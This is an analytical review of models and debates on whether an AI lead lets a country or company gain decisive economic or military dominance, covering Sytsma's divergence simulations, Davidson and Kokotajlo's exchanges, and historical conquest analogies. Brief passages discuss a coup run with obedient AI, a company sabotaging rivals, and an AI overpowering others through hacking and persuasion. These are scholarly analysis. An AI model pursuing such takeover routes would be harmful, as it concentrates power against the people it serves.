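$$\dot{\Delta z} = \xi + \rho \Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z - \tau \max(\Delta z - \Delta h,\, 0)$$

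$$\dot{\Delta h} = \psi + \mu \Delta y + \lambda_h \Delta h$$

where $\Delta y$ is the gap in income per head.

| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$, $\xi$, $\psi$ | The leader's temporary outside advantages in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
| $\lambda_x$ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if diffusion closes the gap, positive if better AI speeds up AI research by more than that | −0.30 to 0.50 |
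| $\lambda_z$ | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself as the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| $\lambda_h$ | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself as the follower builds | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| $\beta$ | How much wider deployment speeds up technology, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| $\rho$ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| $\tau$ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds deployment back | 0.1 to 0.9 |
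| $\mu$ | How much higher income speeds up the growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The first equation contains a minimum because the leader learns only from the AI it actually runs. If it wants to deploy more than its hardware can support, the hardware gap determines how much it learns.

The income gap depends on the other gaps and on ordinary capital such as factories and machines:

$$\Delta y = \alpha \Delta\kappa + (1 - \alpha)(\Delta x + \Delta z)$$

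Here $\kappa$ is the logarithm of capital per worker, and $\alpha$ is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose better technology and wider deployment together make the leader's labour three times as productive as the follower's. The leader's income is at first only 2.2 times as high, because its capital has not yet grown. As investment responds to the higher productivity, the income ratio rises to 3. Sytsma runs the model both with capital that adjusts at once, so that $\Delta y = \Delta x + \Delta z$, and with capital that builds up slowly from savings.

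### When a lead feeds on itself

Take the simplest case, in which hardware is plentiful, capital adjusts at once and the outside advantages have ended. Only two equations matter:

$$\dot{\Delta x} = \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \Delta z, \qquad \dot{\Delta z} = \rho \Delta x + \lambda_z \Delta z$$

Suppose both gaps change at the same proportional rate, $\gamma$. Substituting this into the equations gives

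$$(\gamma - \lambda_x)(\gamma - \lambda_z) = \beta\rho$$

This quadratic has two solutions, which add up to $\lambda_x + \lambda_z$ and multiply to $\lambda_x\lambda_z - \beta\rho$. Every possible path is a mixture of the two, so the lead dies out only if both are negative. That requires

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho$$

In words, the two self-feedback terms must sum to less than zero, and their product must exceed the product of the two cross-feedbacks.

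If both self-terms are −0.14, each gap would halve every five years in the absence of the other. With cross-feedbacks of 0.1 each, the blocs converge, because the product of the cross-feedbacks (0.01) is smaller than the product of the self-terms (0.0196). The slower of the model's two solutions decays at a rate of 0.04 per year, so a lead in both technology and deployment takes 17 years to halve.

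With cross-feedbacks of 0.2 each, the product is 0.04 and the blocs diverge. Each year, each gap loses 14 per cent of its size through catch-up and gains 20 per cent of the other gap's size, so it grows by 6 per cent a year and doubles in about 12 years. A leader that starts 1.5 times as rich as the follower is 2.25 times as rich after 12 years, 5 times after 23 and 26 times after 35. As the gap widens over those 35 years, the leader's advantage in yearly growth rises from about 2 percentage points to about 20.

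The test does not depend on the size of the initial lead. If the test fails, any lead grows, and the leader just reaches a given gap sooner if it starts further ahead.

A bloc can also be ahead in technology and behind in deployment. With cross-feedbacks of 0.2, the sum of the two gaps grows at a rate of 0.06 a year, while the difference between them shrinks at 0.34. Suppose one bloc's technology is 22 per cent better, a gap of 0.2, but its rival uses AI more widely and so has 35 per cent more effective labour per worker, a gap of −0.3. The sum is −0.1, so the rival gains runaway dominance, and the first bloc loses its technological lead after four years.

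In a blog summary of the report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma writes that China's record of deploying technology and building infrastructure on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a separate simulation of the Chinese and US economies, has a similar result. The United States keeps a stable lead in output while AI mainly assists people. Once AI works independently, growth depends more on the number and capability of a country's AI agents, and China may narrow the gap or even overtake the United States.

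### Three routes to divergence

One route is self-reinforcing research, in which $\lambda_x$ is positive. This requires the returns parameter to be far enough above 1 to outweigh what leaks to the follower. The test then fails automatically, because $\lambda_z$ is negative and so the product of the self-terms is negative. Sytsma labels every such run an intelligence explosion, but the gap can grow slowly. At a $\lambda_x$ of 0.01 and with no other feedback, the technology gap would take 69 years to double.

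A lead can also run away while technology diffuses, if the leader learns enough from deployment. This happens in the example with cross-feedbacks of 0.2, and Sytsma calls it a development flywheel. Better AI is put to more uses, and the data and experience from those uses improve the AI faster than the follower can copy it. To show a flywheel on the scale of an intelligence explosion, however, he sets both cross-feedbacks at 0.9, near the top of their range, so their product is twenty times the product of the self-terms.

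The remaining route runs through hardware. When chips are scarce, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap, and the blocs diverge if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

The leader spends its extra income on hardware, uses the hardware to run more AI, and learns from running it. With $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_h$ again at −0.14 and $\mu$ at 0.01, runaway dominance would require a $\beta$ above 1.8, which is outside the range. A $\beta$ above 0.25 is enough if $\mu$ is 0.05, and one above 0.06 is enough if $\mu$ is 0.1.

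Sytsma's range for $\mu$ corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 per cent of national income a year on AI infrastructure. The low end is close to worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, and the high end is comparable to a wartime mobilisation. So this loop is far too weak to produce a runaway at recent levels of spending, but it might be strong enough at several times those levels. A chip shortage slows the leader's deployment but also protects whichever bloc can pay for more chips.

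Recent history gives some reason to doubt this route. Abiri reports that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted 109 billion dollars of private AI investment in 2024, against China's 9.3 billion. The capability gap narrowed anyway. He attributes this to diffusion, helped by falling computing costs. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in under two years.

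According to the blog summary, efficient models like DeepSeek's may close the gap in capability without closing the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. That is true, but the reinvestment loop works only if the leader's extra hardware improves its technology, and the narrowing capability gap casts doubt on that. However, AI revenue in those years was still too small to change either country's income much, so those years were a weak test of the whole loop.

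### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each parameter's value at random from its range. He did 500 runs for each combination of four head start lengths and either fast or slow capital. The head start is how long the outside advantages operate in full before they fade, which is different from a time lead. An outside technology advantage of 0.5 would put the leader 65 per cent ahead after a year.

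His benchmark for extreme divergence is a hundredfold income gap within 20 years. To reach that gap from equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

| Head start | Capital | Blocs converge | Diverge, but less than hundredfold | Reach hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
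| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About half the runs (2,024) reached the hundredfold gap. The share that converged stayed near 20 per cent throughout, because the length of the head start does not enter the stability test. A longer head start and faster capital only moved runs from slow to fast divergence. Few people would call the leader dominant in the runs that diverged without reaching the hundredfold gap, where it was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

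Research was self-reinforcing in 1,942 of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Another 80 got there by reinvestment in hardware, and just two by learning from deployment alone. Learning from deployment often starts to widen the gap, but the leader's deployment soon outgrows its hardware, and any further divergence then has to come from reinvestment. According to the blog summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing research (only three in some runs) and about 14.5 years by the other routes.

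These shares depend on ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs, or about 2,500, had self-reinforcing research. Roughly 78 per cent of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (between 5 and 6 per cent). The overall figure of one half therefore mostly reflects how often the draw for $\lambda_x$ was positive. For a reader who thinks AI research will not be self-reinforcing, 5 to 6 per cent is the better starting point.

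The upper end of that range also rests on a questionable step. Sytsma starts from estimates that automated research could make AI software progress several times as fast. He takes a fourfold speed-up, which adds three times the present growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Then he assumes that half of software progress matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

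$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4 - 1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

He rounds this down to 0.5 and uses it as the largest $\lambda_x$. But the calculation gives a constant difference between the two blocs' growth rates, whereas $\lambda_x$ is a multiplier on the gap between them. The two methods give the same growth difference only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the leader starts 1.65 times as good and grows faster by a constant 0.5 a year, its technology is 100 times as good as the follower's after about 8 years and about 245 times as good after ten. With a $\lambda_x$ of 0.5 and no other feedback, the ratio reaches 100 in 4.4 years and is a 33-digit number after ten.

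There is even less evidence about the cross-feedbacks. Sytsma acknowledges that they have no empirical precedent, and he lets both vary from 0 to 1 to avoid ruling anything out. At 0.5, the middle of that range, a leader with twice the follower's effective workforce would improve its technology about 40 per cent a year faster through experience alone. If both cross-feedbacks are 0.5, their product is 0.25, more than double the largest possible product of the self-terms when research isn't self-reinforcing. An average draw would therefore diverge if hardware were plentiful, so much of the convergence in the simulations must come from the limit on hardware.

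### Could the follower break the loop?

For each run that reached a hundredfold gap, Sytsma went back to when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, and let the follower adopt one of two policies from then on. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains, which slows both research and hardware growth. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, procurement rules and similar barriers.

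| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap prevented, self-reinforcing research | Average delay if not prevented | Hundredfold gap prevented, other routes | Average delay if not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
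| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Denial works well against the slower routes because it weakens several links in the loop at once, but it mostly fails against self-reinforcing research. If the follower starts earlier, strong denial prevents about a quarter of these cases, though that share falls quickly as the gap widens.

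Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing research better than those where the lead grows by slower routes. In the slower runs, strong denial that begins at a fivefold gap already prevents 93 per cent of hundredfold gaps, so a weak policy that began earlier could hardly do better. Strong denial also works about equally well across the early starting points, whereas weaker denial becomes less effective with delay.

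Denial may do poorly against self-reinforcing research largely because the model assumes the policy has a small effect. Strong denial lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.06. Positive values of $\lambda_x$ run up to 0.5, so this cut brings only 12 per cent of them to zero. In the simulations, the policy prevented 11.5 per cent of hundredfold gaps. The same reasoning gives 8 per cent for the medium version and 4 per cent for the weak one, compared with 6 and 3 per cent in the simulations. The match is partly luck, since runs with a small $\lambda_x$ were less likely to reach a hundredfold gap anyway, and a policy can succeed by delaying the gap past year 20. But a policy that cut $\lambda_x$ by 0.3 would presumably look far more effective. The follower would also need control over something the leader cannot do without, and Sytsma does not explain how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would get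 it.

To act early, a government has to recognise a runaway while the gap is still small. A widening income gap is not enough to identify one, because a simple delay in adopting AI also produces such a gap. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has published a simpler model without these feedback loops, in which poorer countries adopt AI a fixed number of years after the frontier economy. In its central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been. This kind of gap closes once growth at the frontier slows, and faster adoption narrows it in the meantime. Sytsma therefore advises governments to track the strength of the feedback, such as how much deployment improves the technology and how much income is invested in hardware.

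### Catch-up that strengthens with distance

In this model, a runaway lead grows without limit because every feedback stays proportional to the gap. Sytsma notes that this result depends on the equations being linear. If catch-up grew more than proportionally as the gap widened, the gap would stop growing at a very large but finite size.

*Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) offers some evidence on which form catch-up takes. It compares two versions of an older theory in which a country's productivity grows through its own innovation and through copying the leader. Suppose the leader grows by 10 per cent a year and the follower's own innovation adds 4 percentage points. In the first version, copying adds 2 points for each multiple of the follower's level by which the leader is ahead, so a follower at half the leader's level gains 2 points and one at a quarter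 gains 6. At a quarter, the follower grows as fast as the leader and the gap stops widening. In the second version, copying gets harder with distance and can never add more than 2 points, so the follower grows by at most 6 per cent a year and keeps falling further behind.

If the first kind of catch-up is added at the same invented rate, with no other feedback, and $\lambda_x$ is 0.1, the technology gap levels off when the leader is about 14 times as good as the follower. Even with a $\lambda_x$ of 0.5, it levels off at about 120 times. The second kind of catch-up would never stop either gap from growing.

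Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the data fit the second better, in which permanent divergence is possible. But only countries with very little schooling were at risk. The estimated threshold in 1960 was an average of 1.78 years of school, and 22 of the 27 countries below it fell further behind the United States in productivity. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold. A bloc with its own AI industry starts out far above any such threshold. Kokotajlo and Davidson argued over whether it would stay there during an intelligence explosion, which data from the twentieth century cannot settle.

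Catch-up could also be much faster than Sytsma allows. He bases his range on studies of how quickly research results become obsolete, and at the fast end the technology gap halves in 2.3 years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper on international pauses in AI development, models a follower six months behind the leader. In the model, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. It closes 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month, which would halve the gap in six and a half months. At that speed, $\lambda_x$ in the earlier example would be about −1.3. Cross-feedbacks of 0.2 would then lead to convergence, and each would have to exceed 0.42 to produce a runaway.

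The comparison is rough because the two models measure capability on different scales. Gan also fits the speed of diffusion to an assumed scenario in which the follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing, so Gan's estimate is no better measured than Sytsma's range. Still, the plausible speeds differ by a factor of four or more, which is enough to change the predicted outcome from runaway dominance to convergence.

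### From income to power

The model assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so a shortage of people never limits output. An appendix relaxes this assumption. While people still do work that AI cannot easily take over, more AI adds less to output, which weakens every loop that runs through deployment. Under Sytsma's formula, such a loop is about half as strong when AI contributes as much to effective labour as people do. In the example with cross-feedbacks of 0.2, halving their product leaves it barely above the threshold, and the gap takes almost five centuries to double instead of 12 years. The runaway would therefore be delayed until AI did most of the work.

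The model also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. An accident that made the leader shut its systems down, or a system that pursued its own goals, would change the outcome in ways the equations do not include.

Income per head is a poor measure of a bloc's strength. If the follower has four times as many people as the leader, roughly China's position relative to the United States, a hundredfold gap per head is only a 25-fold gap in total income. Sytsma illustrates the hundredfold gap with a leader that spends ten times the follower's entire national income on hardware each year, but this comparison holds only if the populations are equal. The model also has only one follower, so it leaves out third countries that could trade or ally with the weaker bloc.

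A 25-fold gap in total income would take years to open, and the follower would keep its army and any nuclear weapons in the meantime. Sytsma states that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to compel others by force, and that its political and military effects would depend on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* makes the stronger claim that growth alone might give a country a decisive strategic advantage.

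## Could a leading country outgrow the rest of the world without fighting?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Tom Davidson argues that larger economies may come to grow faster than smaller ones. The largest could then produce more than 99 per cent of world output, which he thinks would give that country a decisive strategic advantage without it attacking anyone. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would intervene by force.

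### Why a larger economy might grow faster

At present, a large economy doesn't grow faster just because it is large. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both keep doubling every thirty years or so, that ratio will be the same in a century.

Output growth sped up over most of human history. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes this to a feedback loop. Over the last 10,000 years, higher output led to more people, more capital and better technology, which raised output further. The loop weakened when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. AI could restore the loop if AI systems and robots could do all cognitive and physical work, because an economy could then use its output to build more of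 them and so produce more.

Davidson illustrates the result with the formula

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is $k$ times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows two countries that start at 1 and 0.8, with $k = 1$ and no trade or copying between them.

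| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of their joint output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 | 96% |

This is the same hyperbola as in the race between AI developers, and the follower is always 0.25 units of time behind. To express the delay in years, Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of 3 per cent, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually double every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. A gap that large would take 14 years of such growth to open, or seven years if output doubled every year. Davidson thinks output might one day double within weeks.

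Most economists don't expect AI to raise growth enough for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and others to forecast American growth, and the median answer for 2030 was 2.5 per cent a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the economists' 80 per cent range for that scenario as 1 to 7 per cent. A leader with a 14-year lead would start 1.5 times as large as the follower and become 1.6 times as large at 3.5 per cent growth, or 2.6 times at 7 per cent, so its lead would hardly compound.

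The economists' reasons included the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, and an ageing population. However, their scenario stops short of the full automation Davidson assumes, and forecasts for the two cases differ greatly. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the highest recent estimate for AI that replaces only some human labour is a 45 per cent rise in output over ten years, or just under 4 per cent a year. A 2001 paper by Robin Hanson models an economy where machines can do every human task, in which output grows by 45 per cent every year.

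Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. So better AI models alone may not settle whether growth will explode.

### Trade and the one-half condition

The formula treats each country as self-contained, but countries trade. If two countries trade extensively, their combined output determines how fast both grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc with three times its output. Under the formula, the bloc's output would reach infinity before the American economy had grown by more than half. A country or bloc can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output, at least when everyone gets the new technology at the same time.

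A country with a quarter of world output could hardly negotiate trade terms that would raise its share above half. Its share would fall towards zero if it refused to trade, so it would have little leverage. Davidson expects countries to settle on the obvious deal of keeping everyone's share constant. He adds that a century of trade has not given the United States most of world output.

A country with a lead in AI might outgrow the rest of the world without fighting. Davidson's precedent is Britain, whose share of world output rose from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If an early lead in AI raised that ratio eightfold, to 8 to 3, the United States would produce about 73 per cent of world output. The same increase for China would bring its share to two-thirds. The comparison with Britain is loose, because Britain's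 rise took four centuries and started from a tiny base. Britain also never came near half of world output, and the American economy had overtaken it by 1900.

A bloc of allies would start closer to half of world output than any single country. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25 per cent, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. That adds up to 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would fall below half if even Australia left. These shares are also based on market exchange rates, and the bloc's share would be well below half if adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the EU's share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025. The allies would probably need a boost from AI to be sure of a majority.

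### What it would cost to cut ties

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what these companies know before it could make any new advanced chips.

Davidson replies that a country might accept this loss. If the United States already had more than half of world output, and a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its former level, the United States would still have more than half and would still be on course to outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell and only grew more slowly for a time. Because it could withdraw and still outgrow them, other countries might accept a trade deal that let it pull ahead, in which case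 it might not have to withdraw.

He thinks the loss would be brief if growth was already very fast. But under his own formula, recovery is slower than one might expect, because a country with a third of the output also has a third of the growth rate. A country whose output was doubling every year before the break would need almost three years to recover, and one whose output was doubling every week would need almost three weeks. The loss is therefore brief only if the break comes when the explosion is well under way, and by then the leader may not need the break.

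The example also assumes that every country suffers equally. If the leader's growth came mostly from AI and its supply of new chips stopped, the leader might lose far more than a follower whose economy relied less on new chips.

### Can a country keep its technology to itself?

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that others had already developed. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. A country that sold chips or robots abroad would probably also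 struggle to keep foreign engineers from taking them apart.

The leader's own companies would make the problem worse. When an American firm sells a new technology to a German one, both firms gain, and other German firms learn something about how to make it. This reduces America's share of future output, but the seller has no reason to care. To outgrow the world, the government would have to ban many profitable sales, making the country poorer in the short run in return for a larger share later. It could in principle allow the sales and charge other countries for what they learn, but Davidson thinks this would take remarkable coordination.

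He also expects production to move abroad. AI systems could do the thinking anywhere, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. Workers in Germany might therefore follow instructions from American AI to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation there. If several American companies sold AI, competition between them might leave most of the profit with the German manufacturers. A ban on such sales would cost the AI companies much of their revenue, and Chinese companies might take over their customers.

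Davidson leaves open the possibility that the leading country could still outgrow the rest. American companies might keep most of the profits and gradually buy up the world's factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy their technology. But he concludes that outgrowing the rest would probably require a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading.

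He can imagine this happening through a coup. A small group that used obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy could block any trade it disliked. But he thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead its own bloc if it were ahead.

Current American policy partly does the opposite. The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one the Industrial Revolution opened between industrial economies and the rest, and describes the Trump administration as seeking global dominance through technology exports. Exports may earn American companies a large share of the market, but by Davidson's reasoning they also help other countries catch up. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains whose members include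 Japan and Qatar, is closer to the bloc he has in mind, but it would still have to withhold technology from outsiders to meet his condition.

Like the conspirators in Bostrom's example, members of such a bloc might hold back because they fear that a majority of them would later outgrow the rest in the same way. Davidson answers that some groups would take the risk, as people who stage coups do, and that AI might help countries make binding promises never to split. He finds it more persuasive that an ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

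### Would followers catch up while industry was still growing?

In his discussion with Davidson about copying, Kokotajlo objected that a leader months ahead in an intelligence explosion would hardly need to stop its technology from spreading, because human engineers could not keep up with its products. The two also disagreed about what would happen when the leader's software stopped improving.

Davidson expected the follower to roughly match the leader's AI soon afterwards. Factories and robots take longer to multiply than software does, so most of the industrial growth might still lie ahead, and the follower could share in it. Kokotajlo thought the leader would already be building advanced factories while the follower was catching up in software. The leader might own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before the gap closed, and could then cut the others off.

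The leader's size greatly affects how fast its capital would have to double to overtake everyone else's within a six-month lead. The table gives rough estimates, assuming that the rest of the world's capital stays constant and that each country's share of capital equals its share of output.

| Leader | Starting share of world capital | Doublings needed | Longest doubling time that works |
|---|---|---|---|
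| United States | 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
| China | 20% | 2 | 3 months |
| Israel | 0.5% | 7.6 | 24 days |
| Company with $1 trillion of capital | 0.25% | 8.6 | 21 days |

Davidson estimates that just after AI reaches human level, the doubling time would be about a year. At that rate, six months would raise the American share only from 25 to 32 per cent. He agreed that a country that reached a half share in time could outgrow the rest, but said it was hard to know whether capital would double in less than three months so soon after the software explosion. He thought such fast doubling was more plausible if the explosion came late, since robots would have had longer to improve.

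Kokotajlo was more confident, and argued that even Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He counted capital by how useful it would be for further growth, so other countries' old factories might count for little, which would lower the number of doublings in the table. He conceded that a follower with more than ten times Israel's computing power would probably catch up fairly fast.

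They also disagreed about companies like ASML. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits from better chip-making machines, because it could wait six months and do business with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that the leader could pay ASML's suppliers to work for it, hire away ASML's staff, or attempt a hostile takeover. Davidson doubted that this would save much time, since ASML's factories took many years of its suppliers' output to build, and even a much more efficient company would need months to rebuild them. He seems to have the better case, because a delay of several months would use up much of a six-month lead. But his argument would fail if the leader could keep rivals from developing equally good AI for years, which he called Kokotajlo's strongest point.

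Even if American companies built the new factories in Germany, the output would count as German and the German government could tax it. Kokotajlo compared such factories to the railways and plantations in European colonies in Africa and India, which mostly enriched their foreign owners. He is right that a factory's location does not decide who benefits from it. But the colonial powers had armies in those countries, so the comparison does little to support the claim that a leading country could outgrow the world peacefully.

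### Resources in space

Davidson's second argument does not require growth to accelerate. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If technology could capture all the sun's energy, output might rise a billionfold, provided raw materials did not run short. A country could use a temporary lead to claim most of the solar system.

However, a country with 60 per cent of world output might be able to claim only 60 per cent of the new resources, which would leave its share unchanged. Other countries would also have a strong reason to resist if they expected the leader to become powerful enough to dominate them. Davidson leaves the question open. He thinks the first country to reach the resources might still get nearly all of them, or that the leader might reassure the others by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

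The argument is stronger as an account of how a lead could last. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, followers with the same resources will catch up. But if the leader has 90 per cent of world output at the peak of its lead and claims 90 per cent of the solar system's energy and materials, followers would permanently have only a tenth of those resources, even after matching its technology.

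Taking over parts of outer space would probably break an international norm, although Davidson presents economic growth as a route to dominance that breaks none. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate any part of outer space. A leading country might ignore the treaty or find a way around it, but that country could no longer count on others to see its rise as peaceful.

### Could a single company do it?

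In an appendix to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. The first company to automate its research might gain a temporary lead, then use its better products and investors' money to buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. By then, AI would do nearly all of the world's cognitive work, so the company would control almost all of it.

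It would still need factories, machines and robots. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about 400 trillion dollars, or four times yearly world output, so even a trillion dollars a year would not buy enough. The company would have to start with a trillion dollars' worth and make it multiply. If the capital doubled every month for nine months, it would grow to

$$\$1 \text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512 \text{ trillion}$$

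which is more than everyone else has. The company would need to finish before a rival developed comparable AI. After that, the rest of the world would have as much cognitive labour and far more capital. Davidson argued in the discussion that it would also learn more, because it would be producing more machines.

A company's management can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, so diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a country. But the company would have to lobby and litigate for months or years while it built up industrial power that could supply an army, and its government would have strong reasons to stop it.

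Davidson at first counted the nine months from the arrival of human-level AI, and bet against capital doubling every month so early. He later decided to count them from after the software explosion, when the company would have much better AI to design its robots. He also accepted that smarter AI might learn more from each machine it built, which would weaken the advantage of a larger but less advanced economy. This made success seem more plausible to him, though he would still bet against it.

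## How far ahead must a leader be to overpower a rival that also has advanced AI?

A leader that runs out of time to outgrow its rivals might still defeat them by force. The lead it would need depends on what its rivals have. An army with superhuman AI might crush one without advanced AI, but a rival a few months behind would have advanced AI too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use numbered capability levels to illustrate how large a lead dominance might require. (They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) Advocates of a race seem to imagine that AI at some level N would let its owner dominate anyone still at level N − 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance may instead require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15.

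The lead time required depends on the pace of progress. If AI advances one level a month, a fifteen-level gap requires a fifteen-month lead, but if it advances one level a week, fifteen weeks are enough. A high threshold therefore makes dominance harder but doesn't rule it out, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim their argument is conclusive.

### Wars against opponents who were far behind

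Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War is mostly about opponents who have no superintelligence. In Situational Awareness he expects those who have it to dominate "those who don't", and "pre-superintelligence militaries" to be hopelessly outclassed within years. Even in the scenario where he thinks a lead of months could be decisive, the leader hacks militaries that lack superintelligence. Iraq in 1991 similarly had nothing to match the coalition's stealth aircraft and guided weapons, and it could not hit American cities in return.

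However, he writes that if the United States were only two months ahead, both countries would be developing extraordinary new weapons that repeatedly upset deterrence. That sounds like a dangerous arms race, with neither side dominant. So on his account, a lead of months is decisive only if the intelligence explosion is so steep that the follower has nothing comparable when the leader acts.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Kokotajlo uses three campaigns of the early sixteenth century to argue that a much smaller edge has sometimes been enough. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later ruled an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European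 soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

Better weapons helped all three, but Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. By analogy, an AI somewhat better than its rivals at planning, hacking and persuasion might overpower them without new physical weapons.

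Cortés's reliance on native allies complicates the comparison with AI. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Kokotajlo reasonably counts the alliances as part of the Spaniards' skill, but they make the conquest a case of a small group taking over a large coalition from within. A leader in AI could copy it only if other countries were willing to fight on its side.

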